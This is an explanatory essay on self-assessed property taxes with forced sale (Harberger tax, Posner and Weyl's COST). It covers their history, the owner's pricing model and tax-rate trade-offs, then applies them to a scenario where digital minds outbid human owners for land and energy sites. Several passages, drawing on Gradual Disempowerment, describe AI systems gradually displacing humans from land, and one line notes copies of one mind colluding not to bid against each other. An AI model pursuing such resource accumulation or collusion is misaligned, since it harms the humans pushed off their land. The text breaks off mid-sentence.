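# Self-Assessed Property Taxes with Forced Sale, and Whether Digital Minds Could Use Them to Buy Out Human Landholders

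## How a self-assessed tax with forced sale works

Under a self-assessed property tax with forced sale, each owner declares a price for their property, pays a percentage of that price in tax every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Economists mostly know it as the Harberger tax, after the American economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed a version in the 1960s. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, later named it the common ownership self-assessed tax, or COST.

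Supporters like the tax because property moves easily to whoever will pay most for it. If digital minds (AI systems or emulated human brains that can act for themselves) could own property, and were richer and faster than people, the tax might let them buy out the humans who hold land and energy sites. Would that be a fair result of open bidding, or a reason to give human owners a legal right to refuse any offer, however high?

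### The rules

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) sets out the rules in most detail. The government keeps a register of assets, and each asset's owner, rather than an official, sets its declared price. Owners renew their entries at intervals and pay an annual tax on the declared price at a rate fixed in advance. At a rate of 7%, the owner of a house with a declared price of 300,000 pays 21,000 a year.

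From then on, anyone who pays the declared price takes the house, and the owner cannot refuse, ask for more or wait for a better bid. The buyer declares a new price, which may be far higher, and starts paying tax on it. The previous owner can buy the house back at the new price, like anyone else.

The threat of purchase keeps owners from understating their property's value. In the blog post *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner imagines a homeowner who is tempted to declare a value of 1 cent and pay almost no tax, but doesn't because somebody would buy the house at that price.

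This is a large legal change, because ordinary owners can refuse to sell. Posner and Weyl replace that right with a "right to exclude anyone who does not pay the self-assessed price", and they compare the holder of an asset to a tenant of society whose lease ends when somebody who values the asset more turns up. The holder can still make a sale unlikely by declaring a price that nobody will want to pay. *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, a University of Chicago Law School summary of the scheme, describes people keeping their things "nearly out of reach" and compensating society for it. At a 7% tax rate, that compensation is 7,000 a year for each extra 100,000 of declared price. The money goes to the public, and one use that Posner and Weyl consider is a basic income for everybody.

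### Where the idea came from

*Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016), which supplies most of the mathematics behind Posner and Weyl's proposal, traces similar arrangements as far back as ancient Rome. Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who became provisional president of the new Republic of China, proposed an early version in modern times. Sun admired Henry George, the American writer who wanted to tax away the rent of land, and shared his view that society as a whole creates land value. Progress and Poverty's essay *Henry George and Sun Yat-sen* retells a story from Sun's lectures in which a drunk man in Australia bids on a cheap plot, ignores it for a decade, and becomes the richest man in the country because a city has grown around it. Sun concluded that the man's millions belonged to everybody.

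Sun wanted owners to value their own land, rather than rely on government valuers as Western land taxes did. As Schiffrin explains in *Sun Yat-sen's Early Land Policy* (1957), the state would always have the right to buy the land at the owner's figure, which would deter owners from naming too little, while the yearly tax would deter them from naming too much. The tax was light, with an initial rate of 1% in Sun's 1924 lectures. Only the state could buy land this way, so a rich neighbour could not use an owner's declaration to force a sale.

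At a conference on tax policy in Santiago in December 1962, Harberger proposed opening the purchase to everyone. Latin American governments could not get accurate valuations of farms and houses, so he suggested that owners declare values publicly and be required to sell to any bidder who would pay "say, 20 percent more than the declared value" (Harberger 1965, in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*). He said the scheme would be self-enforcing, leave no room for corruption and cost almost nothing to run. Lawyers disliked the idea of forcing people to sell. Harberger replied that owners who had declared the price at which they would be willing to sell could hardly object to getting 20% more.

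The 20% margin distinguishes Harberger's rule from the later proposals. Under his rule, an owner with a reservation price of 120,000 (the lowest price at which she would willingly sell) could declare 100,000 and never have to sell for less than she would accept. Posner and Weyl's rule has no such margin, so its results depend on whether owners declare their reservation prices, as Harberger assumed they would.

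The economist Nicolaus Tideman studied that behaviour more closely in 1969. Weyl and Zhang credit him with showing that the tax tends to make sales more likely, and call this the closest earlier idea to their own, though he did not model what the extra sales were worth to society. The law professor Saul Levmore discussed self-assessment for real estate in 1982 and, like Harberger, saw it mainly as a way to raise revenue.

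Weyl and Zhang, and then Posner and Weyl, gave the tax a new purpose, which was to discourage owners from holding out for much more than the lowest price they would accept. Under ordinary ownership, any seller has some reason to hold out, so some buyers walk away even though they value the property more than the seller does. The tax makes holding out expensive. Posner and Weyl wanted it to cover most kinds of property, and presented the proposal to general readers in *Radical Markets* (2018).

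### How an owner chooses the declared price

An owner who declares a low price pays less tax but risks having to sell the property at that price. A higher price makes a sale less likely and brings in more money if one happens, but it raises the tax every year. Epstein (2014), in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, says that any self-assessment scheme must at minimum "bite both ways". An owner who could overvalue or undervalue the property without cost would do so. Whether the two pressures balance at the property's true value depends on the tax rate.

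Weyl and Zhang work this out first for a single period, with an owner who cares only about expected money. Let v be what the asset is worth to the owner if she keeps it, t the tax rate and p the declared price. Let F(p) be the probability that the period's bidder values the asset at p or less, so that 1 − F(p) is the chance of a sale. The owner picks p to maximise

p(1 − F(p)) + vF(p) − tp

The first term is the price multiplied by the chance that somebody pays it. The second is the value of the asset multiplied by the chance that she keeps it, and the third is the tax, which she owes in either case. Setting the derivative to zero gives

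p − v = (1 − F(p) − t) / f(p)

where f(p) is the density of bidder values at p, or roughly how fast the chance of a sale falls as the price goes up. Since f(p) is positive, the owner declares more than her true value when the chance of a sale at her chosen price is higher than the tax rate, and less when it is lower. She declares exactly v when t = 1 − F(v). That last quantity is the turnover rate: the yearly chance that a buyer appears who values the property more than its owner does.

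The reason is easier to see after some rearranging. The owner's expected payoff is equal to

(p − v)(1 − F(p) − t) + v(1 − t)

and only the first part depends on the price. Weyl and Zhang read it as the profit of a trader who sells a share 1 − F(p) of the asset to buyers and buys a share t of it from the government, both at the price p. Someone who sells more than she buys wants a high price, and someone who buys more than she sells wants a low one. If the two shares are equal, she gains nothing by shading the price in either direction.

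Posner and Weyl show the same result with an example in which the tax and the turnover rate are both 30%. If an owner raises her price a little above her reservation price, she has a 30% chance of collecting the increase from a buyer, but she pays 30% of the increase in tax either way. Her expected gain equals the extra tax, so she has no reason to ask for more than the property is worth to her, and she will not ask for less because she might lose it. If the tax is only 10%, the increase still brings in 30% of its amount on average but adds only 10% in tax, so she raises the price.

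How far she raises it depends on the spread of bidder values. Take an owner who values an asset at 70,000, and suppose the year's bidder is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100,000. The turnover rate is then 30%, as in Posner and Weyl's example, and the formula gives these declarations:

| Yearly tax | Declared price | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85,000 | 15% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 20% |
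| 30% | 70,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 60,000 | 40% |

With no tax, the owner asks 15,000 more than the asset is worth to her and loses every bidder who values it between 70,000 and 85,000. With a 50% tax, she declares 10,000 less than it is worth to her. This gamble is sensible because she saves 5,000 in tax for certain, against a 40% chance of losing 10,000. But if a buyer comes, she has to sell at a price she would have refused in an ordinary market.

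The same thing can happen at a tax rate that suits the average owner, because turnover rates differ between owners. Suppose a second owner in this market is deeply attached to her property and values it at 90,000, and only one bidder in ten values it more. At a 30% tax she does best to declare 80,000, which leaves her a one-in-five chance of losing the property for 10,000 less than she would willingly accept. Weyl and Zhang acknowledge that no single rate leads owners with different values to declare them all truthfully. In their simulations, a tax equal to the average chance of sale comes close to the best allocation on average, but that does little to help the second owner.

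Because land lasts for more than a year, the value of keeping it depends on future tax bills. Weyl and Zhang show that the link between the tax rate and the chance of a sale also holds in a model with many periods.

Posner and Weyl set the tax below the turnover rate because it also falls on improvements. In another of their examples, an owner can spend 75,000 to make an asset worth 100,000 more, both to her and to any buyer. With a 30% tax, she would declare the higher value, pay 30,000 more in tax and keep 70,000 of the gain. That is less than the work costs, so she would not do it. With a 10% tax, she would keep 90,000 and go ahead. Posner and Weyl therefore accept some holding out in exchange for better upkeep.

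Weyl and Zhang suggest a tax rate of about half the rate at which similar assets already change hands, and find 2.5% a year close to the best for a wide range of cases. Posner and Weyl's article gives a likely range of 5 to 10% for most assets, and their book *Radical Markets* proposes 7%, according to the Cato Institute's review. A 7% tax could still be below the turnover rate, even though only about 5% of assets change hands each year in Weyl and Zhang's calibration. Existing sales undercount the buyers who value a property more than its owner does, because holdouts push prices up. In the table above, the turnover rate is 30%, but only 15% of assets sell when there is no tax.

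This assumes that the owner faces an uncertain stream of possible buyers. Posner and Weyl note that if there is only one plausible buyer, the owner and buyer have a reason to collude. The owner declares a low price, the buyer promises to pay more than that if they buy the property, and they share the tax they save. The deal is fragile because the buyer can break the promise and take the property at the low price.

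### Digital minds as bidders

An emulated brain would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person does. Emulations and AI systems would differ from human bidders in ways that matter for the tax. Because they are software, it may be possible to copy one successful mind thousands of times. They may also run much faster than people, which would let them search a whole register of declared prices very quickly. Together they may come to hold most of the world's wealth. They would also have a use for what human landholders own, because their computers would need space and power.

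The scenario assumes these features, and also that digital minds may own property and bid on the register on the same terms as people. Whether a society ought to allow this is a separate question. Weyl and Zhang, and Posner and Weyl, built their models for human owners and firms, so applying them to digital bidders is an inference, not a view that any of the three has stated. In the pricing problem, digital bidders change the distribution of bidder values, F. A human owner with an unusual attachment to a site might have been its highest bidder in a human market. Among bidders with far more money, the chance that somebody values the site more than she does could approach certainty. That chance would be well above any of the proposed tax rates, so the formula would have her declare more than the site is worth to her. The model also assumes that she can pay the tax on that price.

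## The case that the tax is fair to every bidder and seller

Supporters of the tax begin by objecting that ordinary ownership favours whoever already has the property. Bidders in an auction have to outbid everyone else, but an owner can keep her land without outbidding anybody. She can also hold out for an offer far above the lowest price she would accept, even if somebody else could do much more with the land. Posner and Weyl call this a monopoly and think it puts private property in tension with free competition.

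### Why owners hold out

Posner and Weyl give the example of the internet address delta.com. A small internet company called DeltaComm registered it in 1993, and many people looking for airline tickets visited its website by mistake. The airline Delta had more use for the address, but the two companies could not agree on a price. DeltaComm sold it to Delta Financial, which the airline then sued. The airline ended up with the address after four years. Posner and Weyl say the purchase would have taken a minute if DeltaComm had declared a price.

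Holdouts do more damage when a project needs many properties at once, because any one owner can block it. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) describes how this happened when American wireless companies needed frequencies that television stations held. The problem eased after Congress passed a law in 2012 that let regulators move a station to another channel if it refused to sell.

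Better bargaining cannot remove the problem entirely. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time a buyer values a property more than its owner does. They assumed a single owner and a single possible buyer, each of whom knows what the property is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and neither of whom can be sure that the buyer values it more. They also assumed that both act in their own interests, that the owner is free to refuse, and that nobody outside subsidises the deal.

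Anyone who influences the price has an incentive to move it in their own favor. An owner who names the price will ask for more than the lowest amount she would accept, and will lose some buyers who would have paid that amount. If the buyer names the price, he will offer less than the property is worth to him, and some owners who would have sold at his true value will refuse. Splitting the difference between their stated values gives both of them a reason to misstate those values. An outsider could set the price, but without knowing the two true values they would sometimes get it wrong.

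This result depends on the owner's freedom to refuse. William Vickrey, another economist, showed in 1961 that a community could get property to the people who value it most by owning everything in common and auctioning the right to use it. Posner and Weyl imagine a government that owns blocks of flats and auctions one-year leases. Every flat goes to the highest bidder, but tenants have little reason to paint the walls, because they would pay for the paint and then have to bid more to keep the nicer flat the next year. The self-assessed tax is meant as a compromise between this system and private ownership.

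### How much of the waste a tax could remove

Posner and Weyl calculate that when the turnover rate is 30%, a 10% tax would remove about five ninths of the misallocation, at only one ninth of what a 30% tax would cost in lost investment.

The owner in the earlier table, who values her asset at 70,000, provides a check on the five-ninths figure. With no tax, she asks 85,000. There is a 15% chance that the year's bidder values the asset between those two figures, and such a bidder values it on average at 7,500 more than she does, so the expected waste is 1,125 a year. With a 10% tax, she asks 80,000. The chance of a lost sale falls to 10% and the average loss to 5,000, so the expected waste is 500 a year. The tax cuts her markup by only a third but the waste by five ninths, because the sales it restores are the most valuable of those that her higher price prevented.

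Investment works the other way round, since the first improvements that a rising tax prevents are the least valuable. Among improvements that each add 100,000 to an asset's value, as in the earlier example, a 30% tax stops any that cost more than 70,000, and some of those would have produced a net gain of almost 30,000. A 10% tax stops only those that cost more than 90,000, which would each have produced a net gain of less than 10,000. If the costs are evenly spread, the smaller tax prevents a third as many improvements, each worth a third as much on average, so the total loss is one ninth as large. In this model, a very small tax is therefore always better than none.

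Weyl and Zhang quantify the trade-off with the many-period version of their model. In each period, a new buyer arrives and either buys the asset at the declared price or leaves for good. The asset tends to become less valuable to its owner over time, so someone else should eventually own it. Owners also decide how much to spend on upkeep, which benefits later owners as well as themselves.

The model's settings are meant to resemble real markets. Without the tax, 5% of assets change hands each year. The standard deviation of buyers' valuations is 20% of the average, which is near the low end of estimates from auctions of timber, highway contracts and oil rights. In the main case, investment accounts for 40% of an asset's value. The table gives the results for this case and two others. "Gradual" means that an asset slowly loses its value to its owner, as a mine might to a firm that falls behind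 its rivals. "Sudden" is closer to housing, where people are often content until the day they decide to move.

| How the owner's value falls | Share of value from investment | Best yearly tax | Gain in total value at the best tax | Gain at a 2.5% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Gradual | 40% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Gradual | 70% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sudden | 10% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
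| Sudden | 40% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Sudden | 70% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The 2.5% rate does well in every row, which is why Weyl and Zhang recommend it for so many kinds of asset. In Posner and Weyl's summary, the tax usually achieves 70 to 90% of the largest possible gain from better allocation, and weaker investment then offsets 10 to 20% of the achieved gain. The 10 to 20% range fits the main case. In the 2016 draft's other cases, the loss ranges from about 6% of the gain, where investment matters little, to 28%, where it matters most.

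These figures come from a simulation that uses turnover rates for factories and houses, because Weyl and Zhang could not find any for the resource licences that interested them most. They think the tax suits business assets better than homes, because homeowners differ more in how willing they are to sell. Posner and Weyl say that only empirical evidence can settle whether their system would work.

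### Why the proposed rate rises to 7%

The 2.5% rate doesn't account for how a government would use the revenue. Posner and Weyl think the revenue would do enough good to justify a rate of about 7%. A government could use the money to cut other taxes that do economic harm, pay for public goods that raise property values, or fund a basic income.

They also argue that sharing the income from property could encourage investment. A house is worth more if the neighbours look after theirs, and a factory is worth more if its workers are good and voters choose sensible policies. On this view, full private ownership gives the owner a very strong incentive to raise an asset's value, but gives everyone else too little reason to help because they get none of the proceeds.

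A 7% tax would transfer much more to the public than a 2.5% tax. At an interest rate of 5%, the 2.5% tax takes about a third of the income from an asset, and the 7% tax takes nearly 60%. But the argument for the 7% rate is less developed. Weyl and Zhang leave the use of revenue out of their model, and in their main case 7% is the best rate only for allocation. The best rate is half that when they also count the effect on investment.

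### The narrower published version

Weyl and Zhang's 2016 draft already recommended starting with publicly owned resources such as oilfields and radio spectrum, but it also included a version of the model for housing and estimated what the tax would add to the whole economy if it covered all capital. Later versions were narrower. The January 2018 revision of *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) deals with licences for public resources, though licence holders still declare a price at which they must sell. The journal version (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) also covers licences that governments issue for natural resources, such as those for spectrum, fishing and mining.

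By the 2021 manuscript of *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang), regular auctions had replaced the declared price, and the holder's stake in a licence shrank by a fixed share each period. If the share is 10%, a holder who wins the auction pays the government 10% of the second-highest bid and has a full licence again. A holder who loses gives up the licence and receives 90% of the second-highest bid. Weyl and Zhang prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the best share is always between zero (a permanent licence) and 100% (a short-term rental). In their numerical illustration it is 34%, and the gain is about 2%. Milgrom and colleagues had earlier suggested 10 to 20% a year for spectrum.

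This is weaker support for taxing homes than it may seem. A company that buys such a licence knows the terms when it bids, whereas a family that already owns its land outright would have to accept new terms. The auction also lacks one of the original scheme's main attractions, which is that sellers always receive the price they named. A holder who bids 100,000 and loses to a single rival gets only 90,000, because the government takes its share.

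### Applying the case to digital bidders

Extending this case to digital minds is again an inference. Suppose a woman owns a site that earns her 10,000 a year and would earn a digital bidder 100,000. With interest at 5% and the tax at 7%, holding the site costs 12% of its declared price each year. Counting only these yearly earnings, the site is worth about 83,000 to her and 833,000 to the bidder.

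If the bidder buys the site, it produces 90,000 a year more than before, and the seller gets a price that she chose. Rich, fast bidders also benefit an owner who is willing to leave. If she knows that they exist, she can declare 800,000, and a digital mind that searches the register constantly might buy the site within a week. Posner and Weyl suggest letting the tax build up continuously, in which case that week would cost her about 1,100. Interest on the 800,000 would then pay her 40,000 a year, four times what the site did.

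The new owner has to follow the same rules. If it declares a price of 833,000, it pays about 58,000 a year in tax, ten times what the previous owner would pay on a declared price of 83,000. Anyone who values the site more can buy it at that price. A supporter could add that letting only humans refuse a sale would give one group a privilege that the tax otherwise denies to everyone.

Legislatures have also weakened landowners' rights before to make room for a valuable new use. Posner and Weyl recount that, under the common law, landowners owned the air above their land without any upper limit. Once aeroplanes existed, owners could have charged airlines for passage, so American legislatures cut these rights back to the space below flight paths. The comparison only partly supports the tax, because the air at that height was worth almost nothing to the people underneath, whereas a home or a farm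 may be most of what its owner has.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has also written a book about a society of brain emulations, defends the tax on different grounds in *Yay Stability Rents*, a post about property in general on the blog Overcoming Bias. He says that an owner who insists on keeping a property harms everyone who could use it better, much as a polluter harms people who breathe the air. The tax makes the owner pay for "the social cost of stability". Hanson would refund the money within groups of similar owners, so that only those who put unusually high values on their property would pay on balance.

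A reader of the post objected that this would still shift wealth from people attached to a place to people who don't mind moving, and that the attached majority is probably poorer already. If digital minds can run on any computer with enough power, they may have very little attachment to any one place. Whether the payment is fair depends on whether people were entitled to stay put, and the pollution comparison assumes that they were not.

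### Where the efficiency argument gets weaker

Part of the economic case for the tax might not hold when the bidders are digital minds. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies when nobody can be sure that the buyer values the property more than the seller does. But if digital minds reliably earn ten times as much from a site as its human owner does, both sides know that a sale would create value. Without the tax, the example site is worth 200,000 to the owner and 2 million to the bidder, so any fixed price between those figures would suit them both, and the owner could keep her right to refuse. She might still delay the sale by haggling for a larger share, but the theorem no longer shows that waste is unavoidable.

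Competition between buyers has a similar effect. Weyl and Zhang consider an auction in which the owner's declared price is the minimum bid. That price affects the outcome only if exactly one bidder values the asset more than she does, because two or more such bidders push the price up by bidding against each other. The tax that allocates the asset best equals the chance that there is exactly one such bidder. For the owner who values her asset at 70,000, that chance is 30% with one bidder, 12% with ten and less than 1% with twenty. Digital minds could easily supply more than twenty bidders, so the best tax might be close to zero. The main exception would be if thousands of copies of the same mind agreed not to bid against each other.

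The auction also gives the owner more of the gain from a sale. If two digital minds both want the example site, they bid the price up towards 833,000, its value to them, even if the owner has set a low minimum. Under Posner and Weyl's rule, the first buyer to accept her declared price gets the site. If she has declared only 83,000, the buyer keeps the other 750,000 of value. She named that price, but only because she did not know what the site was worth to somebody else.

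Also, every owner in Weyl and Zhang's model was once a buyer, and all buyers' values come from the same distribution, so one tax rate can suit most owners reasonably well. A society in which humans and digital minds both owned land would lack that common distribution. A human owner might face a higher-value bidder almost every year, while a digital owner might face one every twenty years. A 7% tax would be far below the human owner's turnover rate and slightly above the digital owner's rate of 5%.

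The holdout argument is strongest for projects that need many adjoining plots. A digital company might want fifty plots for a computing centre and its power supply, and competition between buyers would not stop one owner in the middle from demanding a fortune. Posner and Weyl explain that under the tax, a developer could outline an area on a map and immediately see the total price of everything inside it. The owners would not know anyone was interested until the purchase. This is a real advantage, but it supports a power to assemble land for large projects better than it supports making every isolated house subject to forced sale.

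The claim that land goes where it produces most depends on measuring value by what people will pay, as the models do. In the example, the digital bidder offers more because it can earn more from the site, and its customers presumably benefit. But a very rich bidder might offer just as much for a site it barely uses, and that purchase would also count as an improvement in the models.

### Whether rich buyers could torment poor owners

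Some early readers of Posner and Weyl's article worried that a rich person could use the tax to hurt a poorer enemy, for instance by buying jewellery that the enemy loved. Posner and Weyl reply in a footnote that such jewellery should rarely change hands, so the tax on it would be very low and its owner could protect it cheaply by declaring a high price. If somebody bought it anyway, the price would fully compensate the owner, leaving her no worse off than a seller today whose asking price a rich buyer meets. The law also already has ways to deal with spite, such as the rules against building a fence just to annoy a neighbour.

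The promise of compensation does not require the buyer and seller to be equally rich. Suppose a woman would not part with a ring for less than 10,000, and the tax on it is 0.5%. She can declare 10,000 for 50 a year, and she receives that amount whether the buyer is a neighbour or a billionaire. (Whether money can make up for the loss is a separate question.)

The cost of protection does depend on the buyer's wealth. If her enemy would pay at most 20,000 to upset her, she can keep the ring safe for slightly more than 100 a year. If the enemy is rich enough to spend a million, the same safety costs 5,000 a year. The tax rate is just as low, but she has to pay it on a price that reflects somebody else's wealth.

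Posner and Weyl recommend low taxes for heirlooms and high ones for property that is most useful when combined with other property, such as urban land. They also suggest basing each category's rate on how often its assets currently change hands. If digital buyers raised the yearly turnover of land from 5% to 20%, a rate set at half of turnover would rise from 2.5% to 10%, so their purchases would make it more expensive for the remaining human owners to stay.

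Rules against spiteful bids would not help human landholders, because a digital mind that wants a site for its computers means no harm to the person who lives there.

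## The case that it would move human land to digital owners

A buyer who means no harm can still push an owner off her land under this tax, because the price she must declare to keep it depends on what the buyer would pay. The case that this would steadily move human land to digital minds is an inference from the tax's rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) does not discuss the tax, but it describes a wider version of the worry. AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and the rising costs could put necessities out of reach even while the economy grows. In an ordinary market, renters and people who still need to buy are the most exposed. Someone who owns her land outright can refuse to sell, but the self-assessed tax would take away much of that protection.

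### What it costs to stay

Let R be the site rent, meaning what the use of a site is worth per year to a particular user. Let r be the interest rate, t the tax rate and V the most that this user would pay for the site. Buying it costs the user rV a year in lost interest and, at a declared price of V, another tV in tax. The user breaks even when the two costs add up to R, so

V = R / (r + t)

and the tax takes a share t/(r + t) of the site rent. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (2021), which suggests taxing land at about 5% a month, reaches a result that fits this formula. With interest at 0.5% a month, such a tax would collect 10/11 of the rent of land.

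In the running example, with interest at 5% and the tax at 7%, the formula gives a value of 83,333 for the human owner and 833,333 for the digital bidder. If she declared her own value, she would pay 5,833 a year in tax. But the bidder can buy the site at a profit if she declares less than 833,333, so to be sure of keeping it she has to declare that much and pay 58,333 a year.

She can't afford the tax. The site brings in 10,000 and her other income is 40,000, so she would be 8,333 short even if she put all of it toward the tax. The most she could declare and still pay the tax is about 714,000, and the bidder would be willing to buy at that price.

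More generally, let H be the site rent to the human owner, B the site rent to her best-placed rival, Y her other income and C her living costs. Leaving savings aside, she can stay only if

tB / (r + t) ≤ H + Y − C

The left-hand side rises with what the rival could earn, and her own use of the land does not lower it. The tax rate makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same owner and bidder. The last column gives the highest rival site rent at which she could keep the land if she spent her whole income on the tax.

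| Yearly tax | Price that keeps the bidder out | Tax on that price | Left from her 50,000 | Highest rival site rent she could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,666,667 | 16,667 | 33,333 | 300,000 |
| 2.5% | 1,333,333 | 33,333 | 16,667 | 150,000 |
| 7% | 833,333 | 58,333 | −8,333 | 85,714 |

If she needs 20,000 a year to live on, she can stay at a 1% tax but not at 2.5%. Even at 1%, she can stay only if rivals can't earn too much from the site. If digital minds became productive enough to earn 300,000 a year from it, the tax would take all her income.

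In the auction that Weyl and Zhang later proposed for public licences, the holder's payment also depends directly on rivals' bids. If the government's share is 7% and the best rival bids 800,000, a holder who keeps her licence pays 56,000, however little it earns her.

These sums assume that site rents stay constant. If bidders expect rents to grow at a rate g, they will pay R/(r + t − g). With growth of 2% a year, the digital bidder would pay 1 million for the example site, and the tax the owner must pay to keep it would rise to 70,000 a year. A booming digital economy might also have high interest rates, which would help her. At an interest rate of 20% and no growth, the bidder would pay only about 370,000, and she could keep the site for 26,000 a year. The result therefore depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, which is hard to guess for an economy run mostly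 by digital minds.

### Forgone gains and tax bills

A supporter of the tax could reply that staying costs the owner the same amount with or without it. Without the tax, the bidder would pay 2 million for the site, so an owner who stays gives up 100,000 a year in interest. With a 7% tax, she pays 58,333 in tax and gives up 41,667 in interest on the lower price the bidder would then pay, a total of 100,000.

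This is correct, but she can turn down a gain every year for the rest of her life without running out of money, whereas she has to pay a tax bill out of her income. The 7% tax turns seven twelfths of the forgone gain into a tax bill.

She could also rent the site to a digital mind for 100,000 a year. After tax she would keep 41,667, the same as the interest she would earn if she sold at 833,333. Humans could therefore go on owning valuable land under the tax, provided they stopped using it themselves. So the argument applies fully to people who want to live on their land or farm it, but much less to people who hold land as an investment.

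Posner and Weyl discuss owners who are attached to their property but short of cash. They doubt that such attachments are common, and they expect fewer of them in a society where people no longer own things in the traditional sense. They also point out that the tax would lower property prices, because buyers would subtract the taxes they expected to pay from their offers (economists call this capitalisation). A tax of 5 to 10% would cut prices by 50 to 75%. If a 10% tax cuts the price of a house by two thirds, the owner pays a little over 3% of the old price each year. They compare this with about 6% for property taxes and mortgage payments on a typical American house.

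The second reply works well when the rival bidders are other humans. Without the tax, the example site would be worth 200,000 to someone using it as the owner does, and her tax of 5,833 is about 3% of that. But to keep out the digital bidder, she would have to pay 58,333 in tax, or 29% of the untaxed price. Capitalisation lowers both her price and the bidder's, but the bidder's is still ten times hers.

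Posner and Weyl suggest that private insurers could pay the tax in return for a share of the gain when the property is sold. They concede that this works only if the owner accepts some chance of selling, so it would not help someone who means to stay for good. Insurance against rising local prices might suit her better. But she would have to buy it before digital bidders arrived, and after that the insurer could face claims from most of its customers at once.

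They also observe that ordinary property taxes may already drive out owners whose wealth is mostly in their houses. Any tax on market value would rise if digital minds bid up the price of land, so this part of the problem isn't unique to the self-assessed tax. But a government can soften an ordinary property tax by setting low valuations, while under the self-assessed tax a low valuation would let the bidder buy the house.

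### Why sold land would seldom come back

Suppose the owner declares 83,333, and the digital bidder buys the site and declares about 833,333. The original owner has the right to buy it back at that price, but the sale gave her only a tenth of the money. Even if she had sold for 714,000 and found the remaining 119,000, she would own the site again with no savings and the same tax bill of 58,333.

She could look for land elsewhere. Posner and Weyl argue that a homeowner whose house loses value because of the tax will also pay less for the next one. That is true of land that only humans want. If digital minds want the whole district, the next site presents her with the same problem as the last, and she has to keep looking until she reaches land that they have no use for. (Whether the sale price makes up for the move is a separate question.)

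In Weyl and Zhang's many-period model, anyone who sells an asset leaves the market for good, a rule they adopted to avoid the complications of the same people bargaining repeatedly. With digital minds in the market, human sellers would often be shut out because they could not afford to buy again. A digital owner might lose interest in a site over time, as owners in the model do, but the next highest bidder would probably be another digital mind.

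If land passes from humans to digital buyers and never back, even a modest yearly flow is enough to shift most of it. If digital buyers took 5% of the remaining human sites every year, they would own half after 14 years and nine tenths after 45. At 20% a year, reaching those shares would take about three and ten years. The real pattern would be less regular, since buyers would take the most useful sites first and might never want some of the others.

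### How faster trading could raise the rate

Posner and Weyl want to tie the tax rate for each category of assets to how often those assets change hands, because turnover is easy to audit and leaves officials little discretion. The rule makes sense when frequent trading reflects many people wanting to own the same kind of asset, but it has a different effect if the trading consists of digital minds buying out humans.

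In the earlier case, the tax is set at half of turnover and rises from 2.5% to 10% when digital purchases quadruple turnover. For the owner of the example site, this raises the cost of keeping the digital bidder out from 33,333 to 66,667 a year. She could have paid the lower amount by living very frugally, but the higher amount is more than her whole income. Even if she spent nothing on herself, she could pay a tax of at most 5%, so under this rule she would have to leave once turnover passed 10%. Her neighbours' sales can raise her tax even if nothing about her own site changes.

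She could do little to stop the increase. Posner and Weyl worry that in a narrow category, owners might declare higher prices to reduce turnover and so lower their tax rate. This is partly why they prefer broad categories. In a category that covers all real estate, one owner's declared price has almost no effect on the average.

A higher tax also leads owners to declare lower prices, which produces more sales and could raise the rate again, though this feedback levels off. The owner in the earlier example, who values an asset at 70,000, has a 15% chance of selling it when there is no tax, so a tax set at half of turnover starts at 7.5%. The owner then declares a lower price, which raises the chance of a sale to nearly 19% and the tax to just over 9%. Eventually the chance of a sale settles at 20% and the tax at 10%. If the bidder's value could be anything up to 1 million, instead of up to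 100,000, the chance of a sale would settle at 62% and the tax at 31%. These percentages are far too high for real land, which lasts for many years and may go a long time without a serious bidder. In this example, though, richer bidders triple the tax on an owner whose own circumstances stay the same.

The tax rate might fall later. Once digital minds held most of the land, each site would belong to an owner who could use it about as well as anyone else, so sales might become rare again. If turnover returned to 5%, the tax would return to 2.5%, but that would not help the humans who had already left when it was 10%.

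The main reason to keep the rate low throughout is to protect investment, and a high rate most discourages projects that take a long time to pay off. Weyl and Zhang show in *Depreciating Licenses* that, at a tax rate of t, an owner has only (1 − t)^(n+1) of the full incentive to make an improvement that pays off n years later, because she pays more tax on the improved asset every year until then. For an improvement that takes ten years to pay off, she has 76% of the full incentive at a rate of 2.5%, 45% at 7% and 9% at 20%.

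A government that wanted anyone to build power stations or drain fields would therefore have a strong reason not to raise the tax rate as land changed hands more often. Digital owners would also want a low rate if they planned to build expensive computing centres on their land. In Weyl and Zhang's model, the cost of setting up on a new site also favours a lower rate, because it makes frequent changes of owner less worthwhile.

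This protection is weakest for bare land. Posner and Weyl include city-centre land among the assets that keep their value with little or no maintenance, and a tax can't discourage investment that the land doesn't need. They also expect the rate that a society can sustain to rise as information technology develops, a prediction they made in the abstract of an earlier draft. If sensors and image analysis could measure improvements accurately, the government could let owners deduct those improvements from their tax, and a high rate would no longer discourage owners from making them. Digital minds would presumably be good at this monitoring, so their arrival could both bring new bidders and remove the best economic reason for a low tax.

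### Energy sites and farmland

Because digital minds would run on electricity, they might want land far from any city. A hectare of farmland can produce far more energy as a solar plant than as a field. For *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) outlined 736 American solar plants on satellite images, covering more than 90% of the large plants built through 2019. Their benchmark for plants whose panels follow the sun is 0.97 gigawatt-hours per hectare per year, an average output of about 110 kilowatts per hectare. Plants with fixed panels produce slightly more, 1.10 gigawatt-hours, because the panels stand closer together.

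The benchmarks count only the ground under the panels and nearby equipment. At one plant in Nevada, that ground made up 69% of the leased site. If that share were typical, a whole site would yield about 0.67 gigawatt-hours per hectare.

A hectare of American maize yields roughly 11 tonnes of grain, which cont
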